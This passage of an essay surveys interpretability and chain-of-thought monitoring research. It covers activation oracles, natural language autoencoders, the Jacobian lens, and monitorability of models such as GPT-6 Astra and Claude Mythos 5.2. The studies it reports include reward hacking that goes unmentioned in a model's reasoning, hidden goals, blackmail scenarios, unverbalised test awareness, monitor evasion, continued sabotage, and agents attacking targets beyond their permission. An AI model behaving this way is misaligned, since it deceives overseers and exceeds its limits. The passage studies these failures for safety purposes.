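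In 2024 Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Nanda combined these parts with transcoders, as did Xuyang Ge and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai. Ameisen and colleagues say that both groups had already computed attribution graphs for individual prompts, using transcoders and frozen attention, and that the core logic of their own graphs is essentially the same as Dunefsky's. They say their method differs in its cross-layer features, more global pruning, error nodes and more powerful interface. Their companion paper calls the interface one of the most important contributions.

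According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), safety-minded newcomers answered the charge of rediscovering old methods by arguing that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight. Both sides could cite attribution graphs. Critics could point out that testing a mechanism by intervention was an old idea with its own literature. The newcomers could reply that the academic studies mostly located an effect in a neuron, an attention head or a layer, whereas the graphs describe a chain of steps that a person can read.

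### Whether anyone else would have built them

The 2025 method mostly combined existing techniques, and most of that work had been done a year earlier. If Anthropic had never worked on attribution graphs, researchers would still have had them for small open models. Cross-layer transcoders and a good interface would probably have come later, perhaps by a year or two.

Ge's group comes closest to building the same thing without a safety motive. It belonged to a university language laboratory that had released its own chatbot, MOSS, in 2023, and academics can pursue this kind of work out of curiosity. But the group was extending sparse dictionaries just after safety researchers had popularized them. Its work shows that a safety motive was no longer necessary once SAEs were popular, but not that academics would have reached the same point if SAEs had stayed obscure. In that case, they would more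 likely have kept improving causal mediation and patching, which work without a dictionary of features.

Capabilities researchers supplied the models and the gradient algorithm, but the main precursors of attribution graphs didn't come from people trying to improve a product, because an engineer who finds a fault in a model can often collect examples of it and retrain without tracing the cause. Anthropic's business did matter, because it provided the models to study. Ameisen and colleagues thank the company's training teams for producing both of the models they studied, and no outside group could have computed a graph for Claude, however good its method.

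Public and safety money now pay for some of the same tools. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders and making graphs from them, acknowledges German and Canadian public research funding. It also had support from Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival. Libraries are now available and small transcoders cost hundreds of dollars, so a further grant would probably be more useful if it paid someone to find out when the graphs are wrong.

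## Methods that describe a model's activations in words

An attribution graph is hard to use until someone has worked out what its features mean. A newer family of methods avoids most of this work by turning activations directly into words, either as a ranked list or as whole paragraphs. Both are easy to read, but a fluent paragraph can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

### The logit lens

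A language model's last step is to multiply its final activation by a fixed matrix, *W*, which gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, applied the same matrix to activations from earlier layers. This is the logit lens:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*h*))

Here norm rescales the activation *h*, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method needs no training and almost no computing power. It works fairly well in late layers, because each layer only adds to the activation, which by then is close to its final form. It works badly in early layers, where the model may store a concept in a different direction from the one the output matrix reads.

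### Asking questions about activations

In 2024 researchers began to use language models to interpret activations. Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google published Patchscopes, which takes an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into a second prompt, written so that the model's continuation will describe the activation. Haozhe Chen and colleagues at Columbia University published a similar method, SelfIE, the same year. Neither method involves training, so both work only if the model can already interpret an activation in an unusual place.

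In a project called LatentQA, Alexander Pan and colleagues at Berkeley trained a model to describe activations in words. They gave a chatbot an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained another copy of the chatbot to answer questions about the instruction from the activations alone. They could grade the answers because they knew the instruction.

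Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested whether a model trained this way could answer questions very different from those in its training data. The prompt for their oracle contains the number of the layer under study, a placeholder for each activation and a question. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, they add the activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*:

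*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

The scaling gives *v* the same length as *h*, so an activation of length 50 has no more influence than one of length 5.

They trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, it answered Pan's questions about hidden instructions. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens of the text before or after the place the activations came from. Examples of the third kind can be made from any text, so their supply is practically unlimited.

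One test used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier interpretability method did so 4% of the time. In another test, the model followed secret instructions given to it in base64, and the oracle's accuracy was 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than having the model complete a message that begins "The secret is", which doesn't require looking inside the model.

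The oracle's 21% success rate is impressive for a word that appears nowhere in the text, but it was still wrong about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues never trained it to express uncertainty, so it answers even when it has little evidence. An auditor who doesn't already know the secret would struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle can only answer the questions that someone thinks of asking, and a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" may suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did away with the question. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder with a few paragraphs of English in place of the code. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a description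 *z*. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor *R*, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

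The reconstructor learns by ordinary training. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning, because the gradient can't pass through its choice of words. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to better reconstructions.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to a person. In early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far. The autoencoders explain 30–40% of the variance after training on the summaries, and 60–80% by the end of training.

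Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before anything in the message plausibly hinted at it. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language.

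They also looked for cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10 sets the model had never mentioned a test in writing. They also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing tests.

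Since nobody can observe what a model believes, the researchers checked whether their measure of test awareness moved in the right direction. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of tests and fell when they steered away. Rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, although several of the differences could have been noise. The measure also missed cases in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, where it registered less awareness than the model openly expressed in its text.

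The most practical trial used the model with a hidden goal from Anthropic's 2025 auditing experiment. AI agents equipped with a natural language autoencoder could find the root of the model's misbehaviour without access to its training data, while SAEs trained on the same generic text didn't reliably help. However, the autoencoder starts out as a copy of the model being audited, so its weights already contain knowledge of the hidden goal. The answer may therefore have come partly from those weights rather than from the activation, though it would still be useful to an auditor.

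### Could the descriptions be invented?

A verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it can write a plausible paragraph from a faint hint of a subject. One description of an activation from a passage on Korean history mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal records that the passage hadn't named. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such false claims are common and don't become rarer with training. The summaries used at the start may add to the problem, because the prompt for them asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at a given point in the text. The researchers acknowledge that this prompt introduces unknown biases.

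When the descriptions were compared with the original text, claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby positions were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. These checks cover only claims about the text, because there is no known correct answer against which to check a claim about what the model was planning.

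For plans, the researchers could at least test whether the plan described affected the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit", and the descriptions indicated that it had chosen the rhyme before starting the second line. The researchers replaced the references to rabbits in a description with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

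A describing model might also work out what the original text said and answer from that, which is called text inversion. Researchers would then learn nothing from the tool that they couldn't learn by reading the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason why oracles are hard to evaluate. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing for information that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, then gave them only a person's name. For open models, their oracles could name facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figure was 35%.

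In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three copies of the same model each hide a different word: moon, ship or snow. Across four such sets of models, the descriptions gave the right secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Text inversion should produce the same description for all three copies, because they receive the same message. In a similar experiment, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered most of the secret words by describing the difference between a model's activations before and after it learned to keep the secret.

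Descriptions can also reveal what a text implies but doesn't state, such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was better at identifying such attributes from descriptions of four to eight of its activations than from the text itself. This held for nearly all 32 phrasings of the question.

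Critics reply that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation without explaining what the activation represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev's experiment on a similar system. The descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same criticism in its title.

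The experiments with secret words are strong evidence that the descriptions contain information beyond the original text, but they don't help an auditor decide whether a given sentence in a description is true. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test by other means.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee's team at Anthropic returned to the logit lens and corrected its main fault without using a second model to write descriptions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would change the final activations at the same position and all later ones. The answer for one prompt is a matrix of gradients, called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

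*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*(ℓ) *h*))

Suppose the output matrix decodes the first number in an activation as "spider" and the second as "web", but a middle layer stores "spider" in the second. The logit lens would decode the activation (0.2, 3) as "web". If later layers swap the two numbers, *J* swaps them too, giving (3, 0.2), and the Jacobian lens correctly decodes the activation as "spider". Averaging over many prompts shows what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, rather than its effect in one sentence.

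An earlier correction, the tuned lens, trains a map for each layer to match the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps that an auditor would want to see.

They tested the lens on prompts with an unstated step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lists for the middle layers, and swapping its direction with the one for "ant" made Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer 6 instead of 8. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

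The directions for words accounted for only about 6–7% of the variance in the model's representation of a concept, but they affected its answers more than that share suggests. When the researchers asked the model to think of something and name it, swapping this part put the new concept among its five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

The researchers compare this arrangement to a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, people become consciously aware of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on whether a language model has experiences.

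The lens has also been useful in audits, especially of the blackmail scenario, in which the model learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written a word, the lists included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words connected with tests and fiction, the share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This agrees well with the 2025 steering experiment on the same model. In most of the responses without a blackmail attempt, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

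The team also used the lens's findings in training. If a model reasons with things it might say, teaching it what to say about a situation might change how it behaves there. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks and trained it to write reflections on the relevant ethical principles. Later, without interrupting it, they asked it to report on a job in which an AI agent had faked a software bug. With the training, its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so the training seems to have worked largely through those directions.

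The three recent methods differ greatly in cost:

| Method | Input | Output | Preparation | Cost of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | An answer | 10 hours on an H100 for a model with 8 billion weights | A short answer for each question |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A description | About 576 H100-hours of reinforcement learning for a model with 27 billion weights | About 500 tokens for each activation |
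| Jacobian lens | One activation | A ranked list of tokens | Gradients from 1,000 prompts | One extra matrix multiplication per layer |

The method that needs the least compute is also the least likely to introduce invented details, because a fixed calculation produces its list of words. But the list doesn't show how the words relate to each other, and the researchers can't make sense of some of the lists.

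### When a concept doesn't appear

The lens's lists can omit a concept that is present in the model. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 text with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines in about the right place, which requires tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the lists. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lists at many positions in the same text.

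Even when a concept appears, the model may be using another copy of it. After researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers conclude that well-practised processing can bypass the directions the lens reads, and warn that well-practised misbehaviour might do the same.

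The lens also has no entry for concepts that take more than one token to name. "Prompt injection", for example, can appear only as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to fill this gap by computing a direction for each candidate phrase. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the lens's lists are mostly noise, and nobody knows whether those layers contain nothing that can be put into words or the lens fails to detect it.

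Natural language autoencoders can also miss information. In the audit of the model with a hidden goal, descriptions from one trained just before the middle layer mentioned the goal, but descriptions from others trained two-thirds of the way through didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that some information can't be put into words. For instance, a model may be unable to describe the trigger for a planted behaviour even when other methods can detect it. Finding no sign of a plan with any of these tools is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

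### Capable models from one source, training and tests from another

These methods need language models that can summarise, answer questions and follow unusual prompts. Capabilities research supplied those models and much of the training technique. For example, the open versions of the natural language autoencoder use GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed to improve mathematical reasoning.

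People interested in safety did most of the other work, though not all of them worked on safety teams. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote LatentQA, is an academic who has long worked on AI safety. Karvonen built the activation oracles as a fellow at MATS, and several co-authors were at Truthful AI, a safety nonprofit. Coefficient Giving paid for two authors' work. Other co-authors were at universities in Switzerland, France and the United States, and Anthropic's researchers ran the experiments on Claude.

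Anthropic developed the two methods from 2026, but the Jacobian lens draws a good deal on outside research. In 2023 Evan Hernandez and colleagues, mostly academics, used averaged Jacobians to study how models recall facts, such as which instrument a musician plays. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the workspace model developed by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux inspired much of the work. Dehaene and Naccache add in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions.

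There is good evidence that natural language autoencoders didn't depend on any one group. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented Anthropic's version during a fellowship there, but the safety researchers Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something similar in 2023, and Chalnev independently built a closely related system. Without Anthropic, outsiders would probably have had a version for small open models at about the same time, though not one for Claude.

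The Jacobian lens is harder to judge. Its mathematics is simple and outsiders can reproduce it, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does with a small example on an open model. Even so, the logit lens had been public for six years before Gurnee's team published the Jacobian lens as a correction to it.

Capabilities researchers also have more reason to want these tools than they had to want SAEs or attribution graphs. The Russian replies were an ordinary product fault, and engineers used a plain-English description to find the bad training data. A company would pay for that even if it had no interest in safety. As with the steering of Sonnet 4.5, it would have less reason to pay for work on whether a model recognises its safety tests without saying so.

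## Written chains of thought

Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs all start from activations, which researchers then have to interpret. A chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, is already in words. Capabilities researchers developed the technique to raise test scores, and it also gave safety researchers a way to monitor models. No other tool is a better argument for waiting for byproducts of capabilities research, but judging by recent models, that research can also take a byproduct away.

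### A way to raise scores

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave language models eight example maths problems with the steps written out. Google's largest model, PaLM, then solved 57% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 18% when the examples gave only the answers. The researchers mentioned that people might also use a model's written steps to find where an answer had gone wrong, but most of their paper is about accuracy.

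Developers of reasoning models turned this prompting trick into a training method. The model writes out many attempts at a problem, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It averaged 74% on a competition for the best American school mathematicians, where OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had averaged 12%. OpenAI showed customers only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the full version itself.

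Two years earlier, in August 2022, the safety researcher Tamera Lanham had proposed overseeing language models by reading their reasoning, provided that researchers could make sure the written reasoning actually produced the answer. Most of the safety work since then has focused on that condition.

### Why hard problems end up in the text

Inside a transformer, information moves only from each layer to the next. A late layer's result can reach the first layer only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads that token. If a model has 40 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, a problem with 100 steps that each depend on the one before needs at least three passes, so the model has to write down at least two intermediate results. Real layers do more than one simple step, and models learn shortcuts, but for any given model some problems are too long to solve in one pass.

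The same example shows when the argument fails. A model with 100 layers could solve the problem without writing anything, and so could a 40-layer model that ran its layers three times before each token, a design called a looped transformer. Even when a model has to write something down, the text only needs to be useful to the model, so it doesn't have to be in English.

A written chain of thought can be relied on to reveal misbehaviour only if the misbehaviour itself, and not just the task, is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. A model can work through a difficult physics problem in the text and still decide in a single forward pass to copy the answer from a file it shouldn't have opened.

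### What models left out in 2025

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention the hints they use. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on the harder of two sets of questions.

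In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI got a much more encouraging result that year. They trained a stronger model on programming tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and used GPT-4o to look for the cheating. GPT-4o caught 95% of it when it could read the stronger model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions.

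The two results are compatible because taking a hint requires no planning, while cheating on a programming task usually requires working out how the tests work and what code would fool them. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this explanation by making the misbehaviour harder. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites their work as showing that models have to reveal their reasoning when tasks are difficult enough.

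The experiments also led many researchers to measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, which is hard to check and probably never completely true. To be monitorable, it only has to let an observer detect the behaviour that matters. A chain of thought that leaves out half the model's reasoning is unfaithful, but it is still monitorable if it includes the model's plan to cheat.

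In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called the ability to monitor chains of thought "a new and fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The 41 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, along with academics and people from safety nonprofits and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They warned that more reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from readable English, that training the text to look good could make it misleading, and that new architectures might not need text at all. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

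### GPT-6 Astra

Fourteen months later, OpenAI published such measurements for its new flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. Some tests plant a hint and ask whether it influenced the answer. Others ask which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether its code cheats. OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean:

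g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, so catching all the cheating isn't enough for a high score.

| What the monitor reads | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
| --- | --- |
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
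| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. Its reasoning is shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to omit what the monitor needs. In several tests the gap largely closes when both models write at length, but in two others it doesn't. In one of these two, health questions come with a patient's opinion, which shifts Astra's answers, but its reasoning contains what looks like an independent argument for the new answer. Astra's wording also matters, since on impossible programming tasks it tended to describe a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing the rule.

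The improvement in the second row is partly real, because Astra's final answers more often mention what influenced them. But OpenAI traced some of the other gains to mistakes the monitor made about GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also measured how well Astra can shape its reasoning on request. Researchers gave it a problem and an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. One instruction was to think about anything except the question, which asked who had been known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Recalling a name doesn't require written steps, so the reasoning text could be about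 anything.

A model that can control its written reasoning could make that reasoning look harmless. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI told it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. If Astra can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, some of that reasoning should therefore still be visible.

However, the number of such tasks is falling. OpenAI says that Astra can do far more than earlier models when it isn't allowed to reason in writing. OpenAI cites AISI's tests, which suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

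OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests suggested that the model behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks from inside the company, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These numbers are less reassuring because monitorability also fell. OpenAI's production monitor reads the reasoning as well as the actions, and if the simulation used the same kind of monitor, it could have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. Missed cases are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because much serious misbehaviour, such as deleting a user's data without asking, shows up in the actions.

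### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's models appear to be moving in the same direction. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 often recognised that it was being tested or graded, and that this awareness was "not always verbalized". Lindsey later found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that this ability had also grown in Astra, along with Astra's control over its text. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the Claude model's safety report, notes that Anthropic also found stronger covert capabilities, though not strong enough to overturn its case that the risk is low.

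Lindsey reported the finding while explaining his team's new priorities, and a team that studies activations stands to benefit if a rival method declines. OpenAI's finding is more convincing because the company has invested heavily in monitoring written reasoning and had good reason to hope for a better result. Both findings show that a monitor has less text to read when a model does a task of a given difficulty, but neither shows that the models are hiding anything in ordinary use.

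### Keeping the reasoning readable

The most important way to protect written reasoning is to avoid rewarding or penalizing its content during training. Baker and colleagues added a penalty whenever their monitor found signs of cheating in the model's reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

Developers can hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its work. The graders then see only the final answer or the finished code, so no reward depends directly on how the reasoning reads. But this means developers who spot bad reasoning can't simply train it away. And because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, training the answer to look respectable might still make the reasoning look respectable.

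This may not be enough. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on its reasoning, but the model's control over its written reasoning still grew during reinforcement learning, and the company doesn't know why.

Measuring monitorability lets developers notice a decline and respond to it. OpenAI's tests need tasks with known answers and a grader to establish what the model actually did. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes a check that is easier to run, in which any capable language model follows a standard prompt to score the text for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything needed to reach the answer. A page of private shorthand might have high coverage but low legibility, while "This is easy, so the answer is 54" is legible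 but has low coverage. Neither score would catch a clear, complete and false account, so the check is better at detecting a gradual decline in either quality than at detecting deception.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes what developers would need before written reasoning could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down, which means testing its dangerous abilities with written reasoning switched off. Each task that no longer needs written reasoning, as in Astra's results, makes this harder to show. The paper suggests that if models stop reasoning in readable text, developers might train another model to translate.

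Some of this work has commercial value. DeepSeek found that an early version of R1 mixed languages in its reasoning, so it rewarded the model for keeping to one language and accepted slightly lower scores in exchange for readable text. But a company that hides the full reasoning from its customers benefits less from making it pleasant to read. Customers benefit even less from tests of whether a model can control its reasoning, or do dangerous things without it. Safety researchers have done most of that work, often inside the companies. People from rival companies signed the 2025 paper together because each company would find it easier to protect readable reasoning if the others did too.

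That cooperation is under strain. Fortune (2026) spoke to safety experts who were alarmed by OpenAI's use of a looped transformer in Astra. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture didn't cause the increase in control, but the experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until no readable reasoning was left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, to lead work on an industry standard.

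### What capabilities research can take back

Companies trained models to write out their reasoning because it raised scores, not to help anyone read it. They also have good reasons to train models that write less, since customers usually pay for reasoning by the token and wait while the model produces it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens and advertises faster output and lower prices than before. At that rate, 4,000 tokens of reasoning cost 16 cents. A model that gets the same answer with 1,000 tokens saves the customer 12 cents and most of the wait, but it leaves a monitor with a quarter of the text.

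So capabilities research can unintentionally reduce the monitorability it once provided. But Astra is one generation of one company's models, and OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the change in future training. Much of the gap closes when Astra writes at length, so developers could also recover some monitorability by having models reason for longer on high-risk work, though this would take extra compute that they didn't previously need.

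OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability a "core goal" of its research, and in the system card the company promises not to accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are well behaved. It is also looking at alternatives, including monitors that read activations. If OpenAI keeps the promise, readable reasoning will survive partly because people concerned about safety defended it. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, says the chances are "very high" that within a year written reasoning won't be able to do the job OpenAI now gives it.

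Even if that forecast is right, the tool will have been worth having. If reading the reasoning works from late 2024 to late 2027, its users get three years of benefit from an invention that no charity had to pay for. OpenAI says, according to Gizmodo, that monitoring has already helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. It has also revealed discrepancies that a monitor reading only the outputs would have missed. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview take over a task where small acts of sabotage had already begun. An early version of the model continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%. When the model did continue, its outputs were much more likely than those of earlier models not to match its reasoning.

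Written reasoning is still useful for Astra, too. AISI put the model in simulated security exercises, where it sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Its reasoning showed that in some of these cases it had recognised the replies as automated, whereas its actions alone could have been explained by a misunderstanding.

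A funder in 2022 would have gained almost nothing by paying someone to invent chain-of-thought prompting, because Google did it for its own reasons and other laboratories would have found it soon afterwards. Paying for tests of whether the reasoning could be trusted would have been a better use of the money. The funder also could not have known how long written reasoning would stay useful, and its replacements take years to build. Safety researchers first tried SAEs on language models in 2022 and did not find out where simpler methods beat them until 2025. Anyone who waits for written reasoning to fail before starting on a replacement would have neither for some time.

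## Companies that sell interpretability

Customers, rather than charities, could pay for the interpretability tools that might replace written reasoning. The teams that build models will buy these tools if understanding a model helps engineers improve it, whatever they think about AI risk, but they won't buy them just because the tools would help everyone else.

Let *c* be the cost of a tool, *p* the extra profit it brings the buyer, and *s* the benefit to everyone else from safer AI. A company buys the tool if *p* > *c*, but the tool is worth having if *p* + *s* > *c*. The market therefore fails to supply tools for which

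*p* < *c* < *p* + *s*

A company will buy a $2 million debugging tool that saves it $5 million, but not a $2 million audit that earns it $1 million in customers' trust, even if the audit would spare other people $10 million of harm. Lawsuits can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes others, and a company that expects to pay has more reason to prevent that harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

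### Improvements credited to interpretability

Potts, a Stanford researcher, credits interpretability with several improvements, starting with Zeiler and Fergus's classifier. Another is better state-space models, such as H3 and BASED, which Potts says the discovery of induction heads led to. Induction heads are attention heads that find the last time the current word appeared and promote whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace once, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". State-space models, an alternative to transformers, keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every word, so they need less computation on long texts but are worse at this sort of copying.

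He also cites register tokens. Image transformers tend to store information about the whole picture in patches of plain background, which makes those patches less useful for other purposes. Adding a few blank tokens gives the model somewhere else to store that information. Another of his examples is positional encodings, which encode each word's position for a transformer. Early versions gave every position its own code and did not extend well to long texts. Researchers studied why and found better schemes, which helped make today's very long prompts possible.

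Potts is answering sceptics who see little interpretability in the major advances in data selection, network design, training and efficiency. He argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks behave, and that even informal analysis counts as interpretability. By that definition he is almost certainly right, since engineers always look at what their models do. But the definition weakens the case for a market in specialised tools. Of his examples, positional encodings matter most to leading language models, and he calls that work interpretability only "in a broad sense".

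The examples also don't show that anyone would pay for interpretability. Anthropic's interpretability team published its work on induction heads, so the designers of state-space models could use it for free. A company can't easily charge for an insight that can be explained in a paper, so it has to sell software, expertise or access to something its customers can't build themselves.

### Goodfire

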